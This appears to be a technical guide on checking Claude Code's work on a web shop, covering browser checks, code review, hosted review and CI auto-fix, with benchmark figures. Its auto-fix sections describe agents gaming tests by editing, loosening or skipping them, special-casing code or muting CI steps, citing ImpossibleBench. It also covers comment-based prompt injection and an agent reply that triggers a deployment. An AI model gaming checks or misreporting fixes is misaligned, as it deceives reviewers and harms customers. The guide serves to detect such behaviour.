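| Grok 4.6 | 30.6% | 55.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19.4% | 47.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.7% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

Six of the seven models did better when they could see and use the app, most by a wide margin. The seventh, Sonnet 5, went from three solved tasks to none. Each model had only one attempt per task, so a difference of three tasks could be due to chance.

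These figures overstate how much the browser would help with an ordinary bug. Most of the gains came from tasks that required information found only in the running app or its other materials, such as a drawing that the finished program had to match. A model without screenshots had little chance on these tasks. Where the instructions and code already specified the correct behaviour, the average gain was close to zero, with large differences between models. The NaN error probably belongs in this group, since a careful reader can find it in three lines of code. The researchers also tested Claude Code, but only with access to the app, so the study does not show how much the browser helps it.

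In one of their examples, continued testing uncovered a second fault. GPT-6-Astra fixed a fault in resizing an object in a drawing program, then kept using the program and dragged the object outside its frame. The object could no longer be selected, so the model fixed that too. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 fixed only the resizing.

*Coding with Eyes* (2026) found a much smaller effect by removing visual feedback from one system a step at a time. The system solved 24.79% of its tasks with text alone, 27.64% when it could see the program while looking for bugs, and 28.29% when the part that repaired the code also got a screenshot of the bug. Seeing the program therefore seems to help more with finding a fault than with fixing it. The NaN error fits this pattern, because once Claude finds that the total is wrong when a field is empty, it can work out the rest from the code.

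*Vibe Code Bench* (2026) asked 16 models to build complete web apps from written descriptions. The best model at the time, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of the tests, which followed a user's steps through the app. Models that used a browser more during development tended to score much higher, though the browser may not have caused the difference, since models that program better may also test more carefully.

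### When the agent's own tests pass

*FeatureArc* (2026) measured how reliable agents' tests of their own work are. The agents, nine of which ran in Claude Code, added features to a project in stages and tested their work before finishing each stage. Of the stages that ended with a passing self-test, 52.7% also passed the researchers' hidden tests. The figure was 24.5% when the previous stage had failed. The agents hardly tested more after a failed stage, and they rarely noticed their earlier errors.

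More thorough testing would have prevented only some of these failures. In 239 stages with no failure from the stage before, the agent's checks covered every requirement and passed, yet the hidden tests failed. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these cases. The study covers self-tests of all kinds, not just browser checks, but checking in a browser does not correct a misunderstood rule either.

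*FlowCheck* (2026) had three AI systems build four small apps, including a shop with promo codes, and then change them repeatedly. It compared each version by hand with expected results written in advance and found 23 different failures. Every system and every app had at least one.

### Anthropic's advice on lasting tests

When Claude looks at the basket, it checks only one version of the code, so the NaN error could return if somebody changes the calculation later. As Osmani (2026) points out in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, an automatic test can run again after every change and uses few or no extra tokens. It can also run as one of the CI checks on the pull request.

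According to Osmani, Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the Claude Code team's code. Osmani also argues that a programmer without such tests can supervise only one or two agents at a time. As evidence that checking improves quality, Osmani cites an internal Anthropic experiment in which a separate grader raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. The task was generating structured files, so the result may not carry over to web apps.

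Osmani would start with end-to-end tests, which complete a whole task as a user would, from filling the basket to reaching the confirmation page. When one fails, it can show the failed step and a screenshot, such as a "Place order" button that stayed disabled because the payment form never loaded. A smaller test might report only that something took more than 30 seconds. Osmani also considers end-to-end tests hard to fool because the feature either works or does not, but this is true only of the path the test follows. For example, a test that always enters the discount code SAVE15 would pass even if every customer without a code saw "$NaN".

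Property tests are better at finding such gaps. The programmer states a rule that must always hold, such as "the total is a number and never exceeds the price of the basket", and a program tries thousands of inputs to break it. In the shop, the word "constructor" breaks this rule. JavaScript objects have a built-in property with that name, so the repaired code finds that property instead of a discount rate, and the total is NaN again. Few people would think of trying this by hand, and a property test finds it only if its generated inputs include such words.

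If Claude later rewrites the whole basket, Osmani recommends a differential test, which gives the old and new versions the same inputs and compares the results. This would reveal a change in the basket's total from $25.37 to $25.38. It would not help if the old version was already wrong.

If a test sometimes fails for no reason, the agent learns to rerun it instead of fixing the code. If the tests are slow, the agent runs them less often, which makes it harder to tell which edit caused a failure.

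An agent can also make a failing test pass by weakening the test. To prevent this, Anthropic advises writing the test before the fix. For the empty field, the user would have Claude write a test that expects $29.85, confirm that it fails, and commit it. Claude would then fix the code while a hook blocks edits to the test files.

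## Reviewing the changes before and after they are pushed

A check in the browser covers only the steps Claude tries. In a code review, Claude reads the diff and looks for lines that could go wrong, including in situations nobody has tried yet.

Suppose the discount box now has an "Apply" button. Claude has moved the calculation to the shop's API, which runs this function at every click:

```js
function applyCode(basket, code) {
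  const rate = rates.get(code) ?? 0;
  basket.total = basket.total * (1 - rate);
  return Math.round(basket.total * 100) / 100;
}
```

The total starts at the full price of $29.85. When the customer clicks "Apply" with the code SAVE15, it drops to $25.3725, and the page shows the correct $25.37. But the function has overwritten the full price with the discounted one, so a second click takes another 15% off and the customer pays $21.57. Claude clicked "Apply" once in the browser, saw $25.37 and reported that the page worked.

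### The "Review code" button

In the February version, the "Review code" button at the top right of the diff view had Claude comment on the changes line by line. Anthropic presented this as a way to catch "obvious issues", and the review focused on code that would not compile, definite logic errors, security holes and obvious bugs.

The review left out style, formatting and anything a linter would catch (a linter is a program that checks code against fixed rules). It also left out faults that were already in the project. The double discount was a logic error in new code, so it was the kind of fault the review was meant to catch. If the same line had been in the shop's old basket code, Claude would not have reported it.

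### The /code-review command

The user now types `/code-review` in the prompt box instead. By default, Claude reviews uncommitted changes and any commits on the branch that the user has not pushed. A user who has already pushed everything has to name a target, such as a pull request number, a branch or a file. The command reports bugs and, unlike the button, also reports code that duplicates something the project already has or that could be simpler or faster.

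| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| `/code-review high 1234` | Reviews pull request 1234 at high effort |
| `/code-review --fix` | Reviews the changes, then edits the files to fix what it found |
| `/code-review --comment 1234` | Posts the findings as comments on pull request 1234 |
| `/code-review ultra` | Runs a deeper review in the cloud, which can cost extra |

The effort level runs from `low` to `max` and mainly affects how sure Claude has to be before it reports something. At `low` and `medium`, Claude reports only the findings it is most confident about. From `high` upwards, the review covers more but includes findings that are more likely to be wrong. `low` saves time on a change to the help page, but a higher level suits the discount calculation, where finding a bug that costs money on every order is worth a few false alarms.

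When the user types `/code-review` without a level, Claude Code reuses the last level they typed, even from an earlier session. A programmer who reviewed the help page at `low` on Monday and types plain `/code-review` for the discount code on Tuesday gets another `low` review. Claude Code shows the reused level in a notice that is easy to overlook.

The review runs in the background while the user keeps working. In local, SSH and WSL sessions, the desktop app then shows a card with the findings grouped by file. "Walk through in diff" shows them one at a time, with options beside each line to "Fix this one" or dismiss the finding. "Apply fixes" has Claude address all the findings still open.

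With `--fix`, Claude edits the code before the user has judged any of the findings. The `/rewind` command, which normally undoes Claude's edits, does not cover edits from a background review, so Osmani advises committing first. Osmani also suggests running the review a few times to learn what it catches and where it goes wrong in a particular project.

### A useful finding and a false alarm

A useful finding for the shop might read: "Clicking 'Apply' twice discounts the basket twice. `basket.total` already includes the first discount, so SAVE15 on $29.85 gives $21.57. Start from the full price." It gives the problem, the action that triggers it and a fix. Anthropic's product page *Claude Ship* promises that the hosted review service will report findings in this form.

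The trigger is the most valuable part because the user can try it. It takes a minute to put three items in the basket, click "Apply" twice and see $21.57. Claude can then write a test that expects $25.37 after two clicks, confirm that it fails, and change one line:

```js
basket.total = basket.fullPrice * (1 - rate);
```

The calculation now starts from $29.85 no matter how many times the customer clicks. Removing the code also restores the full price, which it didn't do in the old version.

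The same review could also raise a false alarm that sounds more serious than a double click: "If two customers click 'Apply' at the same time, one customer's discount can change the other's basket." This can happen in programs where several customers share one variable on a server. Here, though, `applyCode` works on whatever basket it receives, and the code that calls it loads the basket of the customer who clicked. That code is in a file outside the diff, and Claude guessed what it did without reading it.

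The two findings look equally convincing on the card. To check them, the user can ask Claude for the exact steps that cause each fault, the wrong result they produce, and the file and line responsible. Claude can supply all of this for the double discount, but to find the line behind the shared basket it has to open the calling code, where it should discover its mistake. The user can also open the shop in two separate browsers, apply the discount code in one, and see whether the other still shows $29.85. This is a good quick test, but it could miss a fault that depends on exact timing.

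Other findings depend on what the shop's owner wants. For example, Claude may report that "save15" in lowercase gives no discount. If no written rule covers this, the user should decide whether it is a bug and add the rule to the project's instructions.

### How the hosted Code Review service works

In March 2026 Anthropic launched a separate service, Code Review, which reviews pull requests on GitHub. The two names are easy to confuse. A programmer runs `/code-review` in a session whenever they like, while an organisation's owner turns on Code Review for chosen repositories, and it then comments on pull requests where the whole team can see the findings. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation as it stood in August, describes a run roughly like this:

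1. Someone opens a pull request, which starts the review on Anthropic's machines. The owner can also have it run after every push, or only when somebody writes `@claude review` in a comment.
2. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code at the same time. Each looks for a different kind of problem.
3. A verification step compares each suspected bug with what the code actually does and discards those that do not hold up.
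4. The service merges duplicates and sorts the remaining findings by severity.
5. It posts each finding as a comment on the relevant line, with a summary for the whole pull request.

In the shop's pull request, an agent looking for logic errors and another looking for security holes might both report the double discount, but the team would get only one comment about it. Verification should remove the warning about the shared basket, provided the verifier opens the file that loads the basket.

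A large pull request gets more agents and a closer reading, while a trivial one gets a light pass. Small changes can still be dangerous. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's March announcement, describes a one-line change to a production service that looked routine but would have broken its login system. Code Review marked the change as critical, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem.

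The service labels each finding:

| Label | Meaning | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Important | A bug to fix before merging | The double discount |
| Nit | A minor problem | A misleading variable name |
| Pre-existing | A bug that was there before the pull request | The old basket page accepts a quantity of −1 |

Unlike the February button, Code Review reports old bugs. When a pull request reorganised some encryption code in the storage software TrueNAS, the service found that existing code next to it was wiping a store of encryption keys at every sync. That find was valuable, but old bugs can also take up much of a reviewer's time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's own team in which one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort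 on existing code.

Code Review does not approve or block pull requests, although a team can build its own rule that blocks a merge based on the findings. Replying to a Code Review comment has no effect. The programmer has to fix the code and push it. If Code Review is set to review every push, it then closes the comment. If it is set to review each pull request only once, it does not review the fix, so if the programmer repairs the double discount but breaks the rounding in the same push, Code Review will not report the new bug.

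A pull request can also have no comments because no review took place. If a review crashes or takes too long, GitHub marks the check as "neutral", just as it does after a completed review, and only the check's title shows that it failed. GitHub's "Re-run" button does not restart the review, so someone has to write `@claude review` again.

### Telling the reviewer what matters

A team can steer the reviews with two text files in the repository. `CLAUDE.md` contains general instructions that Claude follows in all its work on the project. If a pull request breaks one of them, Code Review reports a nit. It also points out when a change makes a statement in the file outdated.

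`REVIEW.md` is only for reviews, and it carries more weight. Code Review gives its text to every agent as the instruction with the highest priority, so it can change what they report and how severe they consider it. For the shop, it might look like this:

```markdown
# Review instructions

Any error in the amount a customer pays is Important.
Style and naming are Nits at most. Report no more than five.

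The shop rounds the basket total once. It does not round each item.
Three items at $9.95 with the code SAVE15 cost $25.37.

If you claim that one customer can change another's basket,
cite the file and line that load the basket.

After the first review, report only Important findings.
```

The lines about rounding give the reviewer a fact it could not work out from the code. Requiring a file and line is meant to prevent false alarms like the one about the shared basket. The last rule keeps a small correction from prompting another round of comments about naming. Anthropic warns against making the file long because that makes the important rules less effective. The rules also have to be in the file itself, because the service does not follow references to other documents.

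Programmers seem to need `REVIEW.md` mostly to make Claude comment less. In *Calming Down Claude's Code Reviews*, mergesort (2026) complains that Claude's comments on GitHub are wordy, and parodies a review of a pull request that changed one piece of text. In the parody, Claude calls the text "beautiful", then asks whether the programmer has considered a different one. The blog alexop.dev draws a similar lesson from the reviewer that the internet company Cloudflare built, which is that much of the improvement comes from telling the model what not to report.

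Until the end of November, the local `/code-review` command read `CLAUDE.md` but ignored `REVIEW.md`. A programmer could get a clean review on their own machine and then several comments on GitHub because the two reviewers followed different rules. Version 2.1.333 changed this on 30 November, according to Start Debugging's *Claude Code 2.1.333* (2026), an article on a site that uses an AI agent for its research and writing. The command now reads the copy of `REVIEW.md` on the repository's default branch, normally main, so a new rule has no effect on local reviews until somebody merges it. Anyone with an older version can put the most important rules in `CLAUDE.md` as well.

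### Availability and price

Code Review started as a research preview for Team and Enterprise plans and left that stage on 15 October 2026. Most reviews now take six to ten minutes, compared with an average of 20 during the preview, according to a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Code 程式碼審查全面開放 效率提升三倍*). On 23 November it became one of the three agents in Claude Ship; the other two are still in beta. Since then, teams have been able to choose a Quick, Standard or Deep review for each repository.

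In March, and still in August, Anthropic put the average cost at $15 to $25 per review, on top of the subscription. A team that opens 20 pull requests a week would pay $300 to $500 a week for one review of each. If the service reviewed five pushes to each pull request at the same average cost, the team would pay $1,500 to $2,500 a week. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* reports that when the service launched, some users thought the price would put off small teams, and others doubted that a 20-minute review was practical for teams with many pull requests.

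These sums may no longer be accurate. KIberblick's *Claude Ship* (2026), a German article about the November launch, found no fixed price per review. Anthropic charges for the tokens, or small pieces of text, that the model reads and writes during each review. A Quick review presumably costs less than a Deep one, and a small pull request less than a large one. The admin settings show an organisation its own average per repository, which is a better guide than the old range. The organisation can also set a monthly limit, after which Code Review skips pull requests and leaves a comment explaining why. If the organisation turns off usage credits, the balance from which Anthropic takes the money, the agents keep running and costing money until somebody turns off Claude Ship itself.

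Enterprise customers can claim between $10,000 and $50,000 in free credits until 15 January 2027, but the credits expire after 30 days. Teams that try the service this way should work out what it will cost in the second month.

Some organisations cannot use the service, including those with Zero Data Retention, the HIPAA configuration or their own encryption keys. Individual programmers on Pro and Max plans cannot use it either, but they can use `/code-review`.

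### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic published several results from its own use of Code Review with the March announcement. The share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before the company introduced the service to 54% afterwards. These figures don't measure how many of those comments prevented a bug that would have mattered. The pull requests themselves may also have changed, since code per engineer had grown by 200% within a year.

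Anthropic also reported that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is impressive if they checked every finding, but the announcement does not explain how they marked them. If only explicit objections counted, doubtful findings that engineers ignored would count as correct.

The share of findings that engineers mark incorrect doesn't measure how many bugs the service misses, because engineers can only mark findings that it posts. Suppose a reviewer reports 200 bugs, and 199 of them are real. The share of incorrect findings is 0.5% whether the code contained 250 bugs, of which the reviewer missed 51, or 1,000, of which it missed 801. A reviewer can also lower this share by leaving out uncertain findings, but it then misses more bugs.

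Pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines received 7.5 findings on average, and those with fewer than 50 received 0.5. That is fewer than 7.5 findings per 1,000 changed lines in the large pull requests and more than ten in the small ones. Large pull requests may contain more simple or repetitive code, or the agents may overlook more when there is more to read. These figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

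Anthropic's Qing Wang (2026) later reported, in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, that the number of merged pull requests in the Claude Code project more than doubled between June and September, while the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. That share is closer to what a team cares about, since an undone change usually means that something went wrong. But the team also runs a separate security review, tries new features on Anthropic's own staff and releases them gradually, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from Code Review. Wang writes that each of these safeguards misses some problems.

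A tester needs code with known bugs to measure both false alarms and misses. If 50 of 100 pull requests each contain one known bug, a cautious reviewer might find 30 of the bugs and raise three false alarms, while a more talkative one might find 45 and raise 60. The cautious reviewer is rarely wrong but misses 20 bugs. The talkative one misses only five, but more than half of its comments are wrong, and people may stop reading them after a week. Which one is better depends on how much harm a missed bug would do, which is greater in code that handles payments than in the text of a help page.

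Anthropic's March announcement contains no test of this kind. A team can run one by taking ten old bugs that reached its customers, restoring the faulty versions on separate branches, and counting how many `/code-review` finds. The team should use an older copy of the project so that Claude cannot look up the later fixes in Git's history. It should also include some changes that caused no trouble, to see how often the review reports a problem that doesn't exist.

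### Can Claude review its own code?

When Code Review launched, one user quoted by InfoQ objected that "Claude is writing the code and Claude is reviewing it", which the user considered below any minimum safety standard. The worry is that a model that makes a mistake when writing code will make the same mistake when reviewing it.

This is most likely when the mistake comes from misunderstanding the request, such as thinking each item should be rounded separately. A reviewer that uses the same model and gets the same request may well misread it the same way and conclude that the code is correct. Asking for the review in the same conversation is worse, because the reviewer also sees Claude's original reasons for rounding each item, which will probably sound sensible.

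The double discount is a different kind of mistake. Claude understood the rule but wrote a line that works for one click and did not consider a second. A reviewer that starts with a fresh context, without the earlier conversation, doesn't inherit the author's assumption that the code works, and its task is to find a way to break the code. The same model should be able to do this, much as a person can find their own mistake when they reread a text the next day. Before opening a pull request, the Claude Code team has one agent write the change and a second review the diff in a fresh context.

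Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a procedure in which agents from two companies review each other's work. The reviewer receives a record of the change and can read the repository, but only the agent that built the change may edit it. Students choose which set-up gives the most independent challenge to code written by OpenAI's Codex. The options include starting a new Claude review with only the change and the current code, asking Codex itself in the same conversation, and giving Claude the full transcript of Codex's work. The transcript explains the change, but it also passes on any mistake in the explanation. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations from the auto mode classifier for the same reason.

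A separate verification step also helps, but only against false alarms. alexop.dev describes a reviewer its author built, in which a stronger model takes each finding separately and tries to refute it. This could well remove the shared-basket alarm. It cannot find a bug that every agent missed, and it can make the review miss more bugs by wrongly rejecting a real one. Adding agents with different tasks is a better way to reduce missed bugs, though it costs more and the agents share the same model's weaknesses.

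Neither *FeatureArc* nor Osmani's internal Anthropic experiment with a separate grader measures how many bugs a model finds in a diff it wrote itself. *FeatureArc* is about tests that agents run, and the Anthropic experiment is about structured files. Researchers could measure self-review directly by giving the same faulty diffs to the original conversation, to the same model with a fresh context and to a different model, then counting the bugs each finds and the false alarms each raises.

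Until such results are available, it makes sense to give the reviewer information that the code does not contain. In an example from Anthropic's online course on reviewing pull requests, a panel in an insurance program requests the same data from another system every time the page redraws. Nothing in the diff looks wrong. The reviewer reports the repeated requests only because it has also read the project's plan, which requires the panel to store the data, since the other system accepts no more than 50 requests a second. The lines about rounding in the shop's `REVIEW.md` also give the reviewer information missing from the code, and somebody who knows how the shop sets its prices has to supply them.

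## Having Claude repair a pull request that fails its checks

An automatic test can catch a bug that both the browser check and the review missed. Suppose the shop's owner wants the basket to show the discounted price beside each item. Claude rewrites the calculation so that it discounts each item, rounds the result to the cent and adds up the rounded prices:

```js
const prices = basket.prices.map(price => round(price * (1 - rate)));
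basket.total = round(sum(prices));
```

Here `round` rounds to the cent and `sum` adds up a list. Three items at $9.95 now cost $8.46 each, so the total is $25.38. The programmer opens a pull request, and one of the CI checks runs this test:

```js
test("rounds the basket total once", () => {
  const basket = { prices: [9.95, 9.95, 9.95] };
  applyCode(basket, "SAVE15");
  expect(basket.total).toBe(25.37);
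});
```

The test fails by one cent. With auto-fix on, Claude tries to repair the pull request without waiting for the programmer.

### One round of auto-fix

In the current desktop app, the pull request appears in a card called "Changes" beside the chat, and the switch for auto-fix is in the menu next to its title. In a local session, a round goes like this:

1. The app asks GitHub for the check results through the GitHub CLI.
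2. When a check fails, Claude reads its output. The useful lines here are "Expected: 25.37" and "Received: 25.38".
3. Claude looks for the cause and edits the code.
4. It commits the edit and pushes it to the pull request's branch.
5. The push starts the checks again, and Claude waits for the new results. If a check still fails, it can try another repair.

Programmers could already prompt Claude to do this. In *Ask Claude Code to fix CI* (2025), a developer asked it to find out why CI was failing, push a fix and make sure it worked. Claude corrected the error, ran the linter and the build on the developer's machine, and pushed. It then checked the CI status at intervals. But it asked for permission at every step, so the developer could not really leave it unattended.

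With auto-fix, the user doesn't have to notice the failure or prompt Claude to fix it. The permission mode still applies, so a user who wants the pull request repaired while they are away needs a mode that lets Claude edit files and run commands without asking.

Auto-fix also can't make the checks run faster. When the feature appeared on Product Hunt, one commenter, quoted in hunted.space's *Claude Code auto-fix*, asked if it would help with builds that sometimes fail after an hour. Auto-fix would save the commenter from watching the build, but three attempts would still take about three hours. For such builds, it helps to have Claude run the failing step on its own machine before each push.

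### The right repair and the wrong one

The item prices on the page can stay as they are. Only the total is wrong, because Claude calculated it from prices it had already rounded. The right repair changes one line of the shop's code:

```diff
  const prices = basket.prices.map(price => round(price * (1 - rate)));
- basket.total = round(sum(prices));
+ basket.total = round(sum(basket.prices) * (1 - rate));
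```

The wrong repair also changes one line, but in the test:

```diff
- expect(basket.total).toBe(25.37);
+ expect(basket.total).toBe(25.38);
```

Both make the check pass, and the desktop app shows the same status afterwards. With the second one, the shop overcharges the customer by a cent, and the check will fail if somebody later corrects the calculation.

Changing a test is sometimes right. If the shop's owner had decided to round each item, the old test would be out of date and $25.38 would be the correct total. The person reading the diff has to know the shop's rule to judge the change, so it helps to have the rule in `CLAUDE.md`.

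The wrong repair can also be hard to find. If the test was already on the main branch, the pull request shows the old amount in red and the new one in green. But if the programmer added the test in the same pull request, the main branch has no earlier version to compare it with, so GitHub's overall diff shows it as a new test that expects $25.38. The change from $25.37 is visible only in the diff of Claude's own commit. After a squash merge, the main branch has no record of that change either.

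There are less obvious ways to get the same check to pass:

| What the agent does | What the diff shows | Why the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Loosens the test | `toBe(25.37)` becomes `toBeCloseTo(25.37, 1)` | The test accepts any total less than five cents off |
| Skips the test | `test(` becomes `test.skip(` | The test no longer runs |
| Adds a special case to the code | A new line that returns 25.37 if the basket has three items | The answer is right for this basket only |
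| Changes the CI settings | `continue-on-error: true` in a workflow file | GitHub ignores the failed step |

The first is the easiest to overlook. Computers store most decimal fractions with tiny errors, so programmers often have good reason to compare amounts approximately. Without the `1`, `toBeCloseTo(25.37)` is harmless, because it allows a difference of less than half a cent and would still catch this bug.

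### How often agents cheat on tests

*ImpossibleBench* (October 2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, is an early attempt to measure this. It alters the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. One version changes an expected value slightly, much like the missing cent. A model that followed the instructions would fail, so every pass meant that a model had taken a shortcut. On real software projects with tests of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. The models' shortcuts included editing the tests and writing special cases for them.

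Most failing checks can be repaired honestly, but the researchers deliberately made that impossible in their tests, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The result therefore doesn't mean that auto-fix cheats in three out of four repairs, but it does show that a capable model may put passing the test above following a written instruction when the two conflict. Some models cheated much less when they could stop and report the conflict, so it is worth giving Claude that option with a line in `CLAUDE.md` such as: "If a test seems wrong, leave it failing and ask."

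Even without cheating, an agent can make a test pass and leave the feature broken, as *FeatureArc* found for agents' own tests. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns reviewers about the same thing. CI catches cruder mistakes, such as calling a function that doesn't exist, but the dangerous ones compile and pass every test. GitHub's examples are a list that skips an entry at a page break and a missing permission check in code that no test reaches.

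There is little evidence of how well auto-fix works. For PR Steward, its newer agent for the same work, Anthropic offers customer statements. On the Claude Ship product page, an engineering director at the Canadian telecoms company TELUS credits PR Steward with helping contributors fix real issues, and a manager at the car dealer Carvana praises how well teams can adapt it. These are opinions that Anthropic chose to publish. A useful measurement would count how many failures the agent repaired, how many repairs changed a test, and how many the team later had to undo.

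### How to judge an automatic fix

A fix that only corrects formatting needs a quick look. For a change to what customers pay, a fuller check takes a few minutes:

1. **Look at the tests and CI settings first.** Open the diff of Claude's own commit and check whether it edits a test or anything in the `.github` folder. A new expected value needs a reason from outside the code, such as a written rule or a decision by the owner. Compare the number of tests that ran with the previous run as well, since a skipped test can be easy to miss in a long diff.
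2. **Reproduce the failure.** Run the test on the code from before the fix. It should fail with the same message as in CI, and pass on the code after the fix.
3. **Put the old test back.** If Claude changed the test, restore the earlier version and run it on the repaired code. If it fails, the check passed only because of the change to the test.
4. **Try an example that isn't in the test.** Five items at $9.95 should cost $42.29 with the discount. Code that rounds each item gives $42.30, and so would code with a special case for three items that otherwise rounds each one.
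5. **Ask for the cause.** "The total adds up prices that were already rounded for display" accounts for the extra cent. "I updated the calculation to match the expected value" does not.

The second step is harder when a test passes on the programmer's computer and fails only in CI. GitHub's *Diagnose CI test failures* gives the example of a test that checks that an order was created today. The result can depend on the time zone. If the programmer is in Sydney and the CI machine uses UTC, the two have different dates for ten or eleven hours of every day. Running the test again in Sydney may never reproduce the failure, but running it with the computer's time zone set to UTC probably will. If nobody can reproduce the failure, Claude's explanation is a guess, even if the next run passes.

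GitHub's guide also recommends checking for new helper functions that do the same job as existing ones. For instance, Claude might write a second rounding function because it didn't notice `round`. The check would pass, but the shop would have two rounding rules to maintain. GitHub warns that later agents will copy the duplicate, and advises searching the repository for an equivalent and having the author combine the two before the merge.

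A team can also prevent some wrong repairs with a hook that blocks edits to test files. The hook stops Claude from changing, loosening or skipping a test to get it to pass, but Claude can still add a special case to the code. Claude then has to ask whenever a test really is out of date.

### Flaky tests and repeated attempts

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. The result may depend on the time of day, network speed, or which of two operations finishes first. Suppose the shop has a test that fails in 20% of runs because the payment page occasionally loads too slowly. If it fails on the discount pull request, Claude may look for a fault in the discount code and change something that was correct. The test has an 80% chance of passing on the next run regardless of that edit, and if it passes, the edit will look like a successful repair.

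If a project has 100 tests and each fails at random in 0.5% of runs, about 39% of runs will contain at least one false failure, assuming the tests fail independently. With auto-fix on, each of those runs can start an unnecessary repair.

The simplest way to tell whether a real bug caused the failure is to rerun the check without changing anything. If it passes, the test is flaky or something outside the project has changed. If it fails again with the same message, a real bug is more likely. Confirming that a flaky test has been fixed takes longer. A test that fails 20% of the time will pass five times in a row about a third of the time, and it takes 14 passes in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

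Rerunning is also risky, because an intermittent failure can be a real bug. If the discount sometimes disappears when a customer clicks quickly, the test for it may fail in one run out of five. With three reruns allowed, the check would pass 99.84% of the time, and the bug would reach customers. A test that keeps needing reruns should be investigated.

Repeated failed repairs usually mean Claude lacks some information. Each attempt counts against the plan's limits and adds a commit that somebody has to read, and later edits may build on an earlier wrong guess. After two failed repairs of the same check, it makes sense to turn off auto-fix and ask Claude to explain the failure. Anthropic recommends this kind of request for Claude Tag, its agent for Slack. The example prompt in its documentation is a request to trace the failure to a cause, ending with "diagnosis only, no fix". The same wording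 should work in a desktop session.

Auto-fix is also a poor choice when the failure is unrelated to the code. If a password used by the CI machine has expired, or the parcel company's test service is down, the right response is to renew the password or wait. An agent that can only edit the repository may instead remove the step that needs the service. It is also better to turn auto-fix off while a colleague is working on the same branch, or while the owner is still deciding what the rule should be.

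### Review comments and Claude's replies

Auto-fix also handles review comments. In a local session, Claude acts on new comments the user didn't write, but only if they come from the repository's owner, a member of the organisation that owns it, a collaborator or a GitHub App, according to Anthropic's desktop app documentation. This stops strangers from directing Claude through comments on open-source projects, where anyone can comment, and reduces the risk of prompt injection. Users can give Claude their own instructions by typing them in the session.

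Since GitHub Apps are on the list, Claude can also edit code in response to an automatic reviewer's findings. This is useful if the reviewer reports the double discount. But if it raises the false alarm about two customers sharing a basket, Claude might add code to protect against something that can't happen. If the team has set Code Review to run after every push, each repair also starts another paid review.

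Claude may reply to a comment as well as change the code. It posts replies through the user's GitHub account, so they appear under the user's name, with a label identifying Claude Code as the writer. A colleague can see from the label that the user may not have read the reply.

Some teams use comments to start programs, and those programs may ignore the label. With Atlantis, for example, a comment on a pull request can apply changes to a company's servers, and a team can write GitHub workflows that start whenever somebody comments. Suppose the shop has a workflow that publishes the branch to the live site if an authorised person's comment contains the words "deploy shop". A reviewer asks how the discount page will go live, and Claude replies that someone has to comment "deploy shop" after the merge. Because the reply contains those words and appears under an authorised programmer's name,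 the workflow publishes the unfinished page.

Anthropic advises teams to check a repository's automation before turning on auto-fix, and to consider leaving it off if comments can trigger infrastructure deployments or other privileged operations. A team that wants both auto-fix and comment-triggered deployments could make each deployment require a separate approval that can't be given through a comment.

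### Auto-fix in the cloud

Anthropic launched auto-fix for cloud sessions in March 2026. The desktop app has to query GitHub for a local session's check results, but in the cloud version GitHub sends Claude an event when a check fails or a reviewer comments. The cloud version requires the Claude GitHub App to be installed on the repository.

For a pull request that began in a cloud session, the auto-fix switch is next to the pull request's title in that session. In the terminal, typing `/autofix-pr` on the pull request's branch starts a new cloud session with auto-fix on. For any other pull request, the user can paste its address into a session and ask Claude to watch it.

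Claude handles each event in one of three ways. If it is confident in a fix and the fix doesn't conflict with earlier instructions, it pushes the change and explains it in the session. If a comment is ambiguous or would affect the program's design, it asks first. If an event is a duplicate or needs no change, it notes it and moves on.

A correct repair of the basket could easily draw an ambiguous comment. The page now shows three items at $8.46 each and a total of $25.37, so a reviewer might write, "This doesn't add up. Please fix." The reviewer may want the shop to round each item, hide the discounted item prices, or add a line explaining the rounding. Rounding each item would change what customers pay and make the test fail again. Claude should ask which change the team wants, but it does so only if it recognises that the comment is ambiguous. The user still has to come back and answer.

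The cloud version doesn't detect new merge conflicts by itself, because GitHub sends no event when a change to the main branch creates one. If a colleague merges a new basket layout that changes the same lines as the discount, the pull request can stay impossible to merge for days even though all its checks pass. The user has to open the session and ask Claude to rebase the branch, which means reapplying its changes on top of the current main branch. Rebasing normally ends with a force push, so in auto mode the request should name the branch and allow a force push.

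### Claude Ship and PR Steward

Auto-fix requires somebody to turn on a switch or ask Claude to watch each pull request. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a package for Team and Enterprise plans that lets an organisation have agents do this work across its repositories. It consists of Code Review, which finds problems; PR Steward, which fixes them; and Claude Approvals, which applies a team's rules on who has to approve a change. Anthropic argues that programmers used to keep up with reviews and approvals because people wrote every line, and that this process is too slow now that agents write much of the code.

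PR Steward runs in the cloud and works on failing checks, merge conflicts and review feedback, including feedback from other companies' review tools. It also keeps pull requests up to date as the main branch changes, which cloud auto-fix doesn't do. After each push, it posts a comment on what it changed and how to undo it. The comment is a good place for a reviewer to start, but the diff is better evidence because the comment is Claude's own description of its work.

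Developers can steer PR Steward by writing `@claude` and an instruction on the pull request, or stop it with `@claude stop`. Anthropic suggests starting in Manual mode, where PR Steward works on a pull request only after a developer comments `@claude steward`. This setting is unrelated to the permission mode of the same name. Once the team trusts PR Steward, it can start on its own.

Anthropic designed PR Steward not to approve or merge anything, and recommends that teams also use branch protection to require the approvals they want. The auto-fix switch is unavailable where PR Steward works on a user's pull requests, which is sensible because two agents pushing different repairs to the same branch would interfere with each other.

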